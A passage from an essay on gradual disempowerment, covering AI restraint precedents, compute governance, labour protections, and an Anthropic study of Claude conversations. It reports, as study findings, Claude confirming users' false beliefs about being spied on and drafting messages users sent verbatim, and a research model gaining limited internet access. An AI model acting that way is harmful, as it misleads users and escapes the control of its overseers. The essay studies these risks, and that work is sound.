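Nuclear weapons also support Mechanize's argument less clearly than its founders suggest. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of these states, such as South Korea, could rely on American protection as a partial substitute for having their own weapons. Maas warns that AI lacks many of the conditions that made restraint easier in other cases. Some abandoned technologies needed long, uncertain development before there was anything to sell, or depended on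 a single institution that could cancel them, whereas AI companies have products to sell at every stage and many competitors.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, export controls and the ethics boards that approve medical research. It concludes that restraint works when someone has binding authority to block a particular decision and anyone who goes ahead anyway faces automatic penalties. Voluntary guidelines consistently fail to restrain determined actors.

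Inspectors also need to be able to find the computers used for AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Matthew Barnett of Mechanize.) Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all of these chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. But a company can run a finished model on a few chips. Governments could therefore stop the training of more capable models much more easily than they could stop employers from using existing ones.

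Even training gets harder to control each year, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors ignore any group of 100 chips or fewer. At the slower rate, 100 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model after a little over six years, and at the faster rate after less than two.

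Peter Barnett also thinks governments could reverse a growth in AI companies' political influence, but that it would be difficult to reverse society's dependence on AI and almost impossible to reverse the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Dependence and company influence make each other worse. He thinks governments may not be able to tell when they are reaching the point of no return, so he recommends preparing early, while it costs relatively little.

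### Laws, contracts and promises so far

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews studies of the early atomic age and finds that a new technology can briefly make ambitious controls politically possible, although most proposals fail. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. AI may have created a similar brief opportunity for ambitious controls.

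Americans, at least, have noticed the danger to jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 per cent said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a Gallup survey earlier that year, 80 per cent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But answering a survey takes little effort, so contracts and laws are better evidence of whether people will act.

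Workers who are hard to replace have won some of the firmest protection against automation. American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. The contract they ratified the following February bans fully automated port equipment and runs until 2030.

Laws have more often protected human decisions than human jobs. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. A European Union directive on platform work, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss workers such as delivery riders. Courts can also check whether people are meaningfully involved in a decision. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber's dismissals of drivers were automated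 decisions, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

A ruling in China came closer to protecting jobs. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators decided that a company had unlawfully dismissed a worker who collected map data. They reasoned that replacing the work with AI was the company's own choice, not an unavoidable change. If the Chinese government supports such rulings because it fears unrest, they resemble the old bans on looms. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace workers, but they don't help people whom companies never hire.

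Elsewhere governments have rejected, delayed or opposed regulation. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, but an amendment has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

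Ten days earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, it promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. By the standard of *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, this kind of promise fails, whereas the dockworkers' contract and California's insurance law give somebody binding power to say no.

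OpenAI, one of the companies that signed, has shown that a leading developer can stop for a while. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, it said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, and a company would have much less reason to stop if its product worked so well that customers no longer needed staff.

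### Do people's judgements stay their own?

People can use their leverage only if they understand what is happening to them and know what they want. Many now ask AI models for help with both. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how often conversations with its Claude models might undermine people's judgement. The study shares two authors with the paper on gradual disempowerment.

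The researchers examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They filtered out purely technical ones and used the model Claude Opus 4.5 to rate three risks in the rest, each from none to severe: that the conversation could lead users to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or to act against their own values. They used software to group and summarise the conversations so that nobody had to read users' messages. The ratings measure potential harm, because the researchers could rarely see what a user did afterwards.

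Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The figure was about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each danger. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs.

In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users asked whether they were right or what they should say, and usually accepted the answer. Claude mostly didn't push them in these directions. About 5 of every 10,000 conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and about 2 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, since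 people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so.

To look for a trend, the researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent of the total. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have had fewer plain errors to complain about as models improved, but the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

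For all three dangers, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted someone else's moral judgement, but stayed high when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training models on such ratings alone might therefore make the problem worse.

Anthropic's training method looked less harmful than that. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to bring out disempowering replies. For each prompt, it chose among up to 32 answers. The answers it preferred were about as likely to undermine the user's judgement as the others, so it did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

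We cannot tell from the study whether people are losing the ability to defend their interests as a group. The rate was highest for relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, though it was about 5 per cent for society and culture. The study also makes no comparison with friends, horoscopes or newspapers, which confirm false beliefs too. But different friends make different mistakes, while one model may give the same bad advice to millions of people.

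### AI advisers on both sides

A good AI adviser might help people act in time, which 80,000 Hours mentions as a reason to expect gradual disempowerment to be solved by default. For example, an honest adviser could tell students that hundreds of firms have quietly stopped hiring junior accountants.

Assistants could also help people to act together. In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins a protest only when enough others have joined. Suppose one of ten workers would strike alone, two would strike if at least two others did, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine others. The first worker walks out, nobody follows, and the strike fails, although all ten would have struck together. An assistant that asked each of them privately could discover this and suggest a day for everyone to start.

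But the employer has assistants too. Suppose one of them identifies the worker keenest to strike, and the employer pays that worker to stay at work. The worker who would strike only with nine others now has eight and drops out. The one who needed eight then has seven and drops out, and so on until nobody is on strike. Binding pledges would prevent this, but the assistant that collected them might belong to a company that sells automation.

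Faithful AI helps whoever uses it, and those who gain from automation may find it easier to pay for the best. A firm that could save $50 million by replacing 1,000 workers has good reason to spend several million to win the dispute. The workers may have just as much at stake in total, but each stands to lose only one salary, and they have to agree on how to share the cost before they can spend anything together. Unions solve this problem for their members, but students who have not yet been hired rarely have a union.

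### Remedies, and signs that leverage is shrinking

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. Limits could include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of competing AI systems. They also suggest conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. In the longer run, they think researchers need to learn "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human values.

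"Gradual Disempowerment" does not claim that its proposals would be enough. It says limits on AI would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by evading it. When the paper came out in 2025, it said that nobody had a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

They also want somebody to measure how much influence people still have. For the economy, they suggest recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how much popular content people still create. For the state, they would track how complex laws are and AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

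Researchers have started on some of this, for example by searching government documents for AI-assisted writing. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads also comes close to measuring who makes a company's decisions. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic analysed Claude users' conversations for outside researchers. It used about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, and the same number from its programming agent for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But the pilot left out data from business customers, so researchers can learn little from it about the firms most likely to replace their staff.

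Some familiar statistics would change too late to be a useful warning. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until machines do half of all tasks or more, so good pay does not prove that workers are still hard to replace. Workers' leverage depends on how much a strike would cost their employer. Suppose a port earns $10 million a day and its dockworkers can hold out for 30 days. The owners would pay up to $300 million to avoid a strike. If they then install standby machines that could handle 80 per cent of the cargo during a strike, it would cost them only $60 million, even though every dockworker still has the same job at the same pay.

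Similar distinctions apply to other kinds of leverage.

| What people can withhold | What would change early | What would change late |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Output that a strike would stop | Wages and the labour share |
| Taxes | Share of public revenue that comes from wages | Quality of public services |
| Custom | Households' share of firms' sales | Whether people can afford necessities |
| Military and police service | Number of people who must cooperate to carry out an order | Whether a crackdown succeeds |
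| Approval of decisions | How often reviewers overrule AI and get their way | Number of decisions that carry a human signature |

Even the early figures can mislead until somebody tests them. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, believing the airlines could not fly without them. The government used supervisors, military controllers and staff who stayed at work to keep at least half of the flights going, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 strikers.

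Governments could learn something similar without a strike by asking ports, power companies and public offices to estimate how long they could operate without most of their staff, and how long without their AI systems. They could also ask them to test these estimates where it is safe. If these organisations could operate for longer each year without people and for less time without AI, people would be losing leverage, even if nobody had yet lost a job.
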